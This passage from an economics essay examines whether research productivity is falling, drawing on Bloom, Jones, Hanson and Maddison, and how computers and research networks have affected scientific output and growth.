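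Research budgets pay for equipment and materials as well as people, and salaries rise over time. So in the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If companies hire the best people first and pay later recruits less, this method gives the later recruits less weight.

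For the whole economy, they measured output as the growth of total factor productivity in each decade. They measured spending using the national accounts' figures for investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books and films. The table shows some of their results.

| Case | Period | Increase in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Years to halve | β |
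|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 | 3.4 |
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 11 | 4.5 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 10 | – |
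| Sales of 469 listed companies | 3 decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 6 | 1.1 |

Most of the 41-fold fall for the whole economy comes from the increase in research effort, since the growth rate fell by less than half. According to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

### Chips, crops, drugs and companies

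Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. They included firms that later faded, such as Fairchild, because omitting them would have understated early research. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the total in 1971. Their main estimate is that research effort rose 18-fold, with a range of 8-fold to 26-fold depending on which spending they counted, but the pace of chip improvement did not increase.

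Chips have the lowest β in the table because they improved so much, even though their research productivity fell quickly. Research productivity fell about 7 percent a year while chip density grew 35 percent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell at a similar rate, but technology improved much less. Companies kept adding chip researchers because better chips were useful in so many other products.

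The researchers compared yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat on American farms with public and private research on those crops. Yields grew about 1.5 percent a year. Research productivity fell in every case except cotton research that covered crop protection as well as seeds, where it rose 1.3 percent a year.

The medical figures depend more on how one measures effort. Between 1975 and 2006, the years of life saved per publication on cancer fell by a factor of 1.2, while the years saved per clinical trial fell by a factor of 4.8. By both measures, cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards, so ideas may get easier to find in a young field before they get harder.

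Three or four industries may not represent the economy, so Bloom and colleagues also used company accounts. Research productivity fell in 88 percent of the companies with data for three decades. This is their weakest evidence, because sales depend on many things besides invention, and companies often grow fastest when they are young, regardless of their research. The main sample also left out decades in which a company shrank, although research productivity still fell at least sixfold when they included those companies.

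### Why researchers might become less productive

The simplest explanation is that people find the easiest ideas first. In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum modelled a related one, in which invention is a random search. A new technique is useful only if it beats the best existing one, so each success makes the next less likely.

Another possibility is that inventors have more to learn. Benjamin Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, starts from the fact that each new inventor has to learn what earlier generations discovered, whereas a machine can pass to a new owner in a day. As knowledge accumulates, inventors can study for longer, or learn a narrower specialty and work with others who know the rest.

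The first microprocessor needed several such specialists. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. The project fell behind until Federico Faggin, who knew how, joined them.

In Benjamin Jones's model, knowledge lies around a circle, and each inventor chooses how wide a segment to master. A wider segment takes more study but lets the inventor carry out more ideas alone. If knowledge deepens fast enough, inventors choose narrower segments and form larger teams. The model also implies that inventors in deep fields should specialize more but not study longer than other inventors, because people would avoid a field that required more years of study for the same income.

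Jones tested this with patents and the ages of 55,000 inventors. Per decade, age at first patent rose by 0.6 years, team size in the United States by 17 percent, and his measure of specialization by 6 percent. Team size and specialization were higher in fields where patents drew on more earlier knowledge, but age at first patent was similar across fields. Among Nobel laureates and great inventors, the average age at their great achievement rose by six years over the twentieth century.

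These trends are too small to explain the whole fall in research productivity. Losing 0.6 years of a 30-year career each decade shortens an inventor's working life by 2 percent per decade. If each invention also takes 17 percent more people, the two effects together reduce output per researcher by about 16 percent a decade. Research productivity in the whole economy fell by about 40 percent a decade. The comparison is rough, since larger teams may make better inventions, and narrow specialists may miss ideas that a broader person would have had.

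Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may be spending more on defensive research, which protects their market position without improving much. This cause is unrelated to the difficulty of discovery, but one cannot distinguish it from scarcer ideas by the value of β. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* illustrates this by comparing research spending to a vehicle's fuel and economic growth to its speed. One can choose a β of 3 to fit a vehicle that burns more and more fuel, but this does not show what is wrong with the vehicle.

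### The choice of benchmark

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, questioned whether constant percentage growth is the right standard. Suppose the same ten researchers raise a crop's yield by one bushel per acre every year. That is 2 percent growth when the yield is 50 bushels, but only 1 percent when it reaches 100. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, the researchers have become half as productive, although they add as many bushels as before. The OECD considers this choice of metric central to the dispute.

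The choice matters a great deal for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold and research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher was adding well over 100,000 times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971.

Assuming no duplication, absolute gains per researcher rise when β is below 1 and fall when it is above 1. For listed companies β is between 0.9 and 1.8, so their results look much less dramatic by DeLong's standard. But for the whole economy β is about 3, and for most crops it is even higher, so each researcher now adds less even in absolute terms. The drug figures don't depend on percentages, because they count approvals.

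Percentages are the relevant measure for whether 2 percent growth can continue. DeLong's objection applies better to the paper's title, and Bloom and colleagues partly accept it. They write that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

### More products and different researchers

In the late 1990s several economists tried to rescue the idea that constant research can sustain constant growth. They argued that a larger economy has more products. If 1,000 researchers work on 10 products and later 10,000 researchers work on 100, each product still has 100 researchers and improves at the same rate as before. Growth hasn't risen despite the tenfold increase in researchers, but nobody has become less productive at improving a given product.

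This explanation was the main reason for studying individual products, and the results are hard to reconcile with it. Research effort rose 18-fold on chip density alone and 23-fold on corn seeds alone. Aggregate figures show that research also became less productive across the whole economy, so new inventions, from the steam engine to gene editing, do not seem to have made up for research getting harder within each product.

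If all the additional researchers went into improving existing products, the few who invent new kinds might still be as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they see no reason why population growth would not also increase the number of people inventing new products.

The quality of researchers may also have changed. A larger share of people now attend college, so the average graduate may be less able than in 1940. If so, the average income of graduates has risen less than the pay of equally able people, and dividing research spending by it exaggerates the growth of research effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they divided by GDP per person instead. Research productivity still fell when they set λ to 0.75 to allow for some duplication.

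A more serious problem is that statistics may have missed much of the research done in earlier decades. Independent inventors and factory workers appeared in the accounts less often than company laboratories did, so some of the measured increase in effort may only be a move into jobs that statisticians count. Jones accepts that research intensity, correctly measured, might not be rising. But the undercount would have to be very large to explain the whole increase in effort. If true effort in the 1930s was five times the recorded amount and recent figures are complete, effort still rose almost fivefold.

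### Patents and the value of ideas

The most direct challenge is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which began as a US Census Bureau working paper in 2025. It followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Because it counted patents instead of inferring the number of ideas from growth, it could examine separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth.

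Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports no general decline in the first step. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen 50 percent since 1977. The ratio varies too much to be sure of an increase, but a large fall would be hard to miss. Firms also now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar, which suggests that the new patents were not merely more trivial. Breakthrough patents are those whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

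The second step also held up fairly well. Firms whose patents grew faster had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed roughly steady. But for the same growth in patents, output per worker grew more slowly in later years, so something other than invention seems to have slowed firms' growth.

Asterisk's explanation is that markets have become worse at rewarding productive companies. National productivity depends on each firm's productivity and its share of the market. Research by Ryan Decker and colleagues suggests that firms have kept improving as fast as before, but less productive firms have gained market share. The stock market also values the average new patent less than it used to. The cause is unclear. Established companies may be using their power to keep competitors out, or regulation may have made it harder for new companies to enter.

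Patents are an uncertain measure of ideas, as the surge in British applications after the 1852 fee cut showed. Large American companies also patented more as they did less science, so the ratio of patents to research spending may partly reflect a change in what they choose to patent.

In the figures of Bloom and colleagues, aggregate research productivity fell about 24-fold between the 1930s and the 1980s, mostly before the patent data begin, and only another 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s. Worse markets since 1977 cannot explain the earlier fall. They also cannot explain why raising chip density took 18 times the effort, since the number of transistors on a chip does not depend on who wins market share.

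The two findings can both be true. If research spending and patents both multiply while growth stays the same, each patent adds a smaller percentage to output. One can describe this as ideas becoming scarcer or less valuable. The distinction matters for policy because better competition might restore growth in one case but not the other.

### If research effort stops growing

Jones's equation also shows how quickly growth would fade if research effort stopped increasing. If technology grows at the rate g₀ at that moment, its growth rate t years later is

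g₀/(1 + β × g₀ × t).

With a β of 3.1, growth that starts at 1.5 percent halves in about 22 years and falls to 0.45 percent after 50. Technology improves by 47 percent over those 50 years, compared with 112 percent if growth had stayed at 1.5 percent.

Research effort could also grow in line with the population. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones divides the 2 percent growth of US output per person since the 1950s into its sources:

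| Source | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| Rising share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Rising education | 0.5 |
| Less misallocation | 0.3 |
| Growing population | 0.3 |
| Rising share of people employed | 0.2 |

Only population growth can continue indefinitely, because time in school and the share of people working in research both have upper limits. If the other sources of growth ran out and population kept growing 1 percent a year, output per person would grow about 0.3 percent a year and take more than two centuries to double.

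Jones calls the figures a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumes that the overall degree of increasing returns is one third, because the data cannot determine both that and the growth of research. The entry for misallocation mostly reflects declining discrimination against women and Black Americans, and it leaves out any worsening in how markets reward productive firms.

Better researchers cannot easily substitute for more researchers. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, 20 years of schooling make her much more productive than someone with none, but the next generation with 20 years will be no more productive than she is. For quality to keep growing, children would have to learn in proportion to what their parents know, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of that.

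The outlook is worse if population falls, as current birth rates in rich countries imply. Between 2015 and 2020 women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average, below the 2.1 needed to keep a population constant. In the same equation, if the number of researchers shrinks 1 percent a year, technology approaches a ceiling about 75 percent above its starting level, an outcome Jones calls the empty planet. Technology approaches a ceiling even in Romer's version, where β is 0.

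Research employment is already growing more slowly. In the United States its growth fell from 3.4 percent a year in 1981–2003 to 2.1 percent in 2003–2018, and in the OECD countries it fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. Adding China and Russia nearly removes the slowdown, but some Chinese research helps China catch up rather than advancing the frontier. US productivity growth has also slowed since about 2003, as the theory predicts, but 15 years is a short period for a test, and weaker competition would have a similar effect.

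Even without machines that could do research, the world is far from running out of potential researchers. Jones estimates that only one or two people in a thousand do research. If China, India and other countries eventually tripled the number of researchers, incomes would be about 44 percent higher, and a sevenfold increase would raise them by 91 percent. Half of these gains, spread over a century, would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016, and removing the barriers they face could raise annual growth by as much as 0.3 points for a century. These increases in growth would be temporary too, but they could postpone the slowdown for generations.

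## What the fifteen-year doubling time reflects

Jones's theory concerns output per person at the frontier, which doubles about every 35 years. Hanson's 15-year figure is for total world output. He got it by fitting curves to two million years of estimated output, not from a theory of research, and looked for an explanation afterwards.

### Fitting growth modes to history

Hanson took most of his 54 data points from a series compiled by Brad DeLong. He first treated the world economy as several economies side by side, each growing at its own constant rate. An economy that doubles faster starts out too small to affect the total but eventually outgrows the others. The best fit had four terms:

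| Term | Doubling time | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 B.C. |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 B.C. |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The growth rate of the total is the average of the terms' growth rates, weighted by the size of each term. In 1903, when the last two terms were equal, world output would have grown about 2.9 percent a year, halfway between those terms' rates of 1.2 and 4.6 percent.

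Hanson could not connect the 58-year term with any particular way of life. It seemed to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum allows. He therefore tried another way of combining an old economy x with a new economy y:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, output is the sum of x and y. If a is large, output is close to the larger of the two, so growth changes abruptly when y overtakes x. If a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. One explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while industry and farming helped each other.

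This second form, which Hanson preferred, needs no unnamed term. But it gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, and industry's contribution does not overtake the older economy's until 2020. The 15-year doubling time then reflects only a stage in a long transition to much faster growth. The evidence for this form was thin, since its total squared error was 8.5 percent smaller than that of the simple sum.

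Both forms predict faster growth than the world has had since 2000, and the second, preferred form is further off. In that form, the weight of the new economy in the growth rate is y^a/(x^a + y^a), which is one half in 2020. The new economy grows about 11 percent a year and the old one hardly at all, so world output should have been growing about 5.5 percent a year by 2020, and the rate should still have been rising. The simple sum implies about 4.6 percent. Actual growth averaged about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

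### How weak the data are

Nobody recorded world output in the distant past, so DeLong estimated it from population, using a relation between population growth and income per person that seems to hold when people are poor. For the time before 10,000 B.C., Hanson replaced DeLong's population figures with two estimates based largely on genetic evidence: about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 B.C. The doubling time for hunting depends heavily on these two numbers.

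The industrial figure rests on better data, but it also depends on the choice of series. In Hanson's data, world output rose 37-fold between 1900 and 2000, doubling every 19 years on average. Growth rates from the economic historian Angus Maddison imply an increase of less than 20-fold, or a doubling time of more than 23 years. DeLong's preferred series grows faster partly because it allows for the value of new kinds of goods, which conventional statistics tend to miss.

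Hanson also refitted both forms using only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted a 35-fold increase over the next century, close to the 37-fold in his data, while the preferred form predicted only 22-fold.

Curves in which growth speeds up continuously, as in Roodman's account, have done worse in some respects. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind that predicted world population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. Hanson's best such curve predicted infinite world output in 2004, with an average error of 10 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for the sum of four terms. Roodman's later version allows for random shocks, so one failed date does not refute the general idea.

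Hanson was mainly interested in whether a still faster mode might follow industry. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) suggested that the economy might change modes within about 50 years and then have a doubling time of between one month and four years. His preferred form of the model later gave doubling times of about two weeks. These forecasts assume that the next change will resemble earlier ones, of which there are at most four. One of the four is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, which is hardly a change in economic growth.

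### World growth by period

In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, Maddison (2003) estimated output and population for most of the world and warned that the figures before 1820 involve more conjecture. Even the later figures are mostly reconstructions, because only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War. The table divides his world growth rates into three parts, using US growth per person for the frontier and world growth per person minus US growth per person for catch-up.

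| Period | World growth per year | Doubling time | Population | Frontier | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% | 74 years | 0.4 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 38 years | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1% | 23 years | 1.6 | 1.9 | −0.4 |

World output grew fast enough to double in about 15 years only between 1950 and 1973. Over the whole industrial era, it doubled about half as fast. According to the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which used an earlier version of Maddison's data, world output grew 40-fold between 1820 and the early 1990s, an average of one doubling every 32 years.

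A negative number in the last column means the average person in the world fell further behind the average American. This can happen even while many countries are catching up. From 1980 to 1992, output per person grew 3.6 percent a year in Asia but shrank 0.6 percent a year in Latin America, 0.8 percent in Africa and 2.4 percent in Eastern Europe. Faster population growth in poor countries also lowers the world average, because it increases the share of people who live where incomes are low.

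The period from 1950 to 1973 was unusual because all three parts were large at once. Population grew about twice as fast as in the previous period, and US growth was the fastest in the table. In both Western Europe and Asia, output per person grew less than 1 percent a year between 1913 and 1950, then an average of 3.5 percent a year between 1950 and 1980. Part of this growth was recovery from the war.

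Recent growth has been closer to the rate after 1973. Hou reports IMF figures of 3.5 percent for 2025, 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, which imply doubling times of 20 to 23 years. World population now grows a little less than 1 percent a year, so output per person grows somewhat more than 2 percent, and catch-up growth is probably positive again. But it depends on fewer countries than the average suggests. In the October forecast, 32 economies account for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April.

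An explanation of the 15-year doubling time therefore has to account for either a 23-year boom or, if Hanson is right about a slow transition, a rate the economy was approaching. The slowdown since 1973 makes the second possibility less likely.

### The growth of scientific journals

Hanson reasoned that a new growth mode should exist on a small scale, already growing at its own speed, long before it changes the growth rate of the world economy. He therefore looked for something that had been doubling every 6 to 15 years before industry took over. Scientific journals seemed to fit, because their number had doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

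His source was the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the statistical study of science in the 1960s. In *The Chicago lectures*, Price put the growth in the number of journals since the seventeenth century at 5 percent a year, enough for a tenfold increase every 50 years. The number grew at this rate even though about two of every three journals ever founded had already closed.

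*Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) attributed this growth to old science producing new science. The average paper received about one citation a year, and a new paper needed about 12 citations to earlier work. Every 12 existing papers therefore supported one new paper a year, which gives annual growth of about 8 percent. The calculation describes a regularity in how scientists cite each other but does not explain who pays for the additional scientists.

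Hanson inferred from the match between journals and the economy that industrial growth might depend on a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists who write clearly for others in their subject. He wrote that the evidence suggested this "only weakly". Farmers' knowledge, by contrast, had mostly spread from place to place along with seeds and tools. In *Did Literalism Save the World?*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes a later version of the idea, in which modern growth began once enough intellectuals gained status by being clear instead of ambiguous.

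One reason for caution is that Hanson had several measures to choose from, so one of them was likely to come close to 15 years by chance. By Price's figures, the number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10 years, while the number of journals doubled only about every 30 years before 1750.

### Newer counts of publications

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four large databases of publications, one of them going back to 1665. They counted all publications up to each year and found that the total had doubled every 17.3 years on average. But the rate changed over time:

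| Period | Doubling time of publications |
|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 18.7 years |
| Since 1952 | 14.0 years |

These results partly support Hanson, because science was growing much faster than world output in the early nineteenth century, as a new mode inside an old economy should. But on his account the new mode keeps its own growth rate, and the rest of the economy speeds up to match it. Instead, growth in publications slowed after 1881, while world output was growing faster than before. The two grew at similar rates only between the Second World War and 1973.

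Other ways of counting give doubling times of 9 to 24 years for recent decades. In an earlier paper with the same title, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) used 755 million references in papers published from 1980 to 2012 to estimate the number of publications in each earlier year. The number of cited works doubled about every 150 years until 1750, then grew slightly less than 3 percent a year until the period between the world wars, and afterwards doubled about every 9 years. Scientists rarely cite very old papers, so this method probably exaggerates growth. The number of new publications a year in the Web of Science, a selective database, doubled only every 24 years between 1980 and 2012.

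Bornmann and colleagues also compared publications with economic output in the United Kingdom, where publications grew 5.0 percent a year and output 3.1 percent. The output figures include inflation, so they are weak evidence of whether science and the economy grew together. Bornmann and colleagues treat money mainly as something science needs, which fits Kuznets's point that growth both funds research and results from it.

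Price expected the growth of science to end soon because he thought the leading countries were running short of people and money. He predicted that their old pattern of growth would break down 30 to 45 years after 1950, though he allowed that developing countries might keep the world total growing at its usual rate. Baker, Powell and colleagues call his prediction of a plateau incorrect in *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020* (2025), and Bornmann and colleagues found no sign of one in publications up to 2018.

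### From research effort to output

Even if research had doubled exactly every 15 years, this would not explain why world output did. Bornmann and colleagues cite evidence that, after adjusting for shared authorship, scientists publish no more papers each than they used to. Publications have therefore grown mostly because there are more researchers. Ideas have also been getting harder to find.

In Jones's equation, if researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the doubling time of technology is β times the doubling time of research effort. If effort doubles every 15 years and β is 3.1, technology doubles every 46 or 47 years. Technology would double as fast as research effort only if β were 1. With the usual allowance for additional equipment, output per person would grow about 2.2 percent a year and double in about 31 years. Total output could then double in 15 years only if population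 grew about 2.4 percent a year, faster than in any period in Maddison's table.

Hanson's idea could still be right if the activity that matters is much broader than research. Research in the narrow sense accounts for only about 3 percent of American output, which is too little to set the growth rate simply by outgrowing everything else. For the second form of his model, Hanson suggested that a doubling time of 6.3 years would need a very broad measure of "scientific"-like activity. But nobody has measured this broader activity over two centuries, so this version is hard to test.

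The pace of training is a weak explanation for the same reason. One plausible set of assumptions about teachers and careers gave a doubling time of 16 years for the number of researchers, but other plausible assumptions gave times from 8 to 54 years. Training also limits the number of researchers, not their output. If that number doubled every 16 years, technology would still take about 50 years to double.

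### Population and slow diffusion

Population growth accounts for much more of the 15-year figure. It contributed 1.9 of the 4.9 percentage points of annual growth in world output in 1950–73, when death rates in poor countries were falling faster than birth rates. If population had grown only 0.9 percent a year and nothing else had changed, world output would have doubled in about 18 years instead of 14. Subtracting the half point of catch-up growth as well raises the doubling time to 21 years.

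The rest of the difference between periods depends largely on how many countries were industrializing at once. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, estimate that the richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as rich in 1950. New technology had spread so slowly that most of the world was growing well below the frontier rate. This left a large stock of tested technology for poorer countries to adopt later.

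Slow diffusion can therefore hold world growth down for a century and then push it above the frontier rate for several decades. The IMF's figures for 2025 show this later boost, with output growing 2.0 percent in advanced economies, 4.5 percent in emerging and developing ones, and 3.5 percent worldwide. If emerging and developing economies slowed to 2.0 percent, world output would take 35 years to double.

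On this explanation, the 15-year doubling time comes from adding a population boom and a burst of copying to frontier growth, not from a single process that naturally doubles at that rate. Neither the boom nor the burst can last. This explanation fits the data better than the journal comparison does, since it also accounts for the slower growth before 1950 and after 1973. However, separating growth into these parts does not show why so many countries began to catch up when they did.

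### Impatience as a limit on investment

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, proposed a limit unrelated to research. He argued that people prefer to consume now rather than later, so they invest only if the return is high enough. If they also expect to be richer in the future, an additional dollar will be worth less to them then, so they demand a still higher return.

In his model, investors require a return of r = p + g, where p is the rate at which people discount the future and g is the growth of consumption per person. With p at 3 percent and g at 2 percent, they require 5 percent. Investors keep only part of what their projects produce, because other people copy the results or benefit in other ways. If they keep half, a project that pays them 5 percent produces 10 percent for society as a whole. Total growth is this 10 percent multiplied by the share of capital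 that goes into making more capital. If that share is 34 percent, the economy grows 3.4 percent a year and doubles in about 20 years.

The model also explains why a very profitable technology may do little for growth. Investors race to be first, so they start a project as soon as it promises an ordinary return, even if waiting for better technology would have made it much more productive. In Hanson's account, this race uses up most of the extra gain. Growth rises substantially only when technology improves even the worst projects that people still think worth funding. Few inventions are useful enough in enough places to do that. Cheaper computers, for example, are of limited use until companies have trained people who understand both computers and the business.

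The 20-year doubling time is not a prediction, however. Hanson put the growth rates of population and consumption into the model and calculated how much people must have been investing. He also chose the figure of one half for the investors' share "somewhat arbitrarily". His estimates for earlier dates show that impatience cannot explain the historical change in growth:

| Year | Total growth per year | Return investors required | Share of capital invested |
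|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.4% | 3.0% | 7% |
| 1825 | 1.3% | 3.8% | 17% |
| 1905 | 2.2% | 4.3% | 25% |
| 1995 | 3.4% | 5.0% | 34% |

These calculations assume that people's impatience stays constant. Growth rises because people find many more projects worth investing in, which Hanson attributes to better technology. Impatience may affect how quickly people take up new opportunities, but it doesn't explain where the opportunities come from. Hanson extended the trend in investment and concluded that very fast growth might begin around 2150. In the 28 years since he wrote, world growth has not had a sustained rise above the 3.4 percent in his table.

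## Computers in research since the 1950s

The spread of computers is a test of what happens to growth when machines take over part of research. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Over that half-century, computers entered every kind of laboratory, but output per person in the United States grew no faster than before.

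### The productivity paradox

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies were spending heavily on computers, but output per hour grew only about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, roughly half its rate in the postwar decades. Economists call this the productivity paradox. Paul David suggested in 1990 that the benefits would come later. Factories had needed about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because their owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine.

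Growth in output per hour then rose to about 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004. Part of the increase came from companies that made computers and chips, and part from businesses such as retailers that used computers to manage stock. Growth fell back to about 1.5 percent a year until 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts it at 2.2 percent a year since then. Single quarters are a poor guide because the annualized rate was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and, according to Quartz (2026), 0.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

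In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that information technology would lift US growth above 3.5 percent a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the American think tank FAI, finds that between 2002 and 2024 total output grew that fast only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession.

### Computers in the laboratory

In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first weather forecasts by computer. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to calculate. Weather services now run far more detailed simulations several times a day, and the useful range of their forecasts has grown by about one day per decade. This improvement required satellites and better ways of combining observations as well as faster computers, because small errors in measurements of the current weather grow until they spoil the forecast.

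Gene sequencing improved much faster. The Human Genome Project took 13 years and cost about $3 billion. According to US government figures, sequencing one human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, and Celera's computers had to fit about 27 million of them together. Better chemistry and optics also lowered the cost.

Chip designers depend on computers even more. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and people drew its layout by hand. Drawing a chip with 23 billion at the same speed per transistor would take ten million times as long, so engineers describe what the chip should do and software places the parts. Companies needed many more researchers to keep chips improving at the same pace, even in this field, where one would most expect progress to speed itself up because better chips make better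 design tools.

In drug discovery, costs rose even as tools improved. Jack Scannell and his colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, chemists had learned to make and test far more molecules, and computers had cut the work of finding a protein's structure. Joseph DiMasi and his colleagues estimate that an approved drug cost $179 million to develop in the 1970s and $2.6 billion by the early 2010s, both in 2013 dollars and including the cost of failures. Other estimates of the recent cost are about half as high, but still well above the 1970s figure.

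One reason is that the tools sped up the early stages of the work. A company still has to test the drug in patients, sometimes for years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Scannell and his colleagues also blame stricter regulation, the difficulty of improving on good drugs that are already cheap, and too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules.

### What BITNET did for scientists

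BITNET, a computer network that linked universities, began in 1981 with a connection between the City University of New York and Yale. It offered email, file transfer and mailing lists on almost 3,000 topics. By 1990, 365 American universities had joined. Because they joined in different years, economists can compare scientists at connected universities with those at universities that had not yet joined.

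In *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009) followed 3,771 American life scientists between 1969 and 1993. On average, BITNET did not significantly increase the number of papers they published. But it raised output by 17 percent at universities ranked 26 to 50 and by 6 percent at lower-ranked ones. It also raised women's output by 13 percent. Scientists at the top 25 universities did not publish more papers, but they published in more frequently cited journals.

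The published version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2010), studied 3,114 scientists and did find an increase, so the average effect evidently depends on the sample. The University of Missouri–St. Louis, where two of the researchers worked, reports that publications at the lowest-ranked institutions rose 18 percent relative to those at the highest-ranked, and that women had a relative gain of 12 percent (UMSL, 2011). One of the researchers, Anne Winkler, thinks women benefited more because household duties had made it harder for them to travel to conferences.

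*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008), a study of papers in seven journals, found that engineers at middle-ranked universities gained the most from email, mainly by working more with colleagues at top-ranked ones. The effect was largest for universities near each other, which suggests that email helped people divide up a project when they could also meet.

BITNET seems to have increased invention as well. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that a connection added about 0.3 university patents a year per 100,000 local residents, or 34 percent of the later average. A different statistical method gave an increase of only 11 percent. The additional patents came mostly from new teams and drew on scientific papers, but the average patent received 13 percent fewer citations than before. Computing directors, not scientists, decided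 when to join, so universities are less likely to have joined because their research was already accelerating.

These gains are useful but small compared with the growth of research. Even if every scientist had become 17 percent more productive, the effect would have equaled less than five years' growth in the number of American researchers at the rate of the 1980s and 1990s.

### Weak links

A computer can solve thousands of equations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which equations are worth solving and which hypothesis to test. If research needs all of these tasks, the slow ones limit the total. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) expresses this with an equation in which Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done:

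Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is ½, the equation becomes

Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …).

Two tasks with 10 units each then give an output of 5. If a computer does 100 million times as much of the first task, output rises to just under 10, and no further improvement in that task can raise it above 10. If σ were 2 instead, the same improvement would raise output from 40 to about a billion. Tasks are weak links when σ is below 1 because each is essential.

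Jones and Tonetti find support for a low σ in what companies pay for computing. If computers could easily replace everything else, companies would have spent a growing share of their budgets on them as they got cheaper. Computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Studies of how easily machines replace workers also mostly give values below 1, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. None of this evidence is specific to research, where σ may be different.

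### Why the gain happens once

Suppose researchers spend 20 of every 100 hours on calculation, and a computer makes the calculation instantaneous. If they still need the other 80 hours, they can finish 100/80, or 1.25, times as many projects in the same time. A faster computer would not increase their output further.

Jones and Tonetti's formula gives the same answer in one case. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share a of total cost, output is multiplied by

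(1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1−σ)),

which is 1.25 when a is 20 percent and σ is ½. This assumes that nobody moves to the remaining tasks. If researchers used their free time on those tasks, the same σ would give a gain of 56 percent.

To see what a gain of a quarter does to growth, multiply research effort in Jones's idea production function by a constant, m. Ignoring duplicated work,

growth rate of A = m × S × A^(−β).

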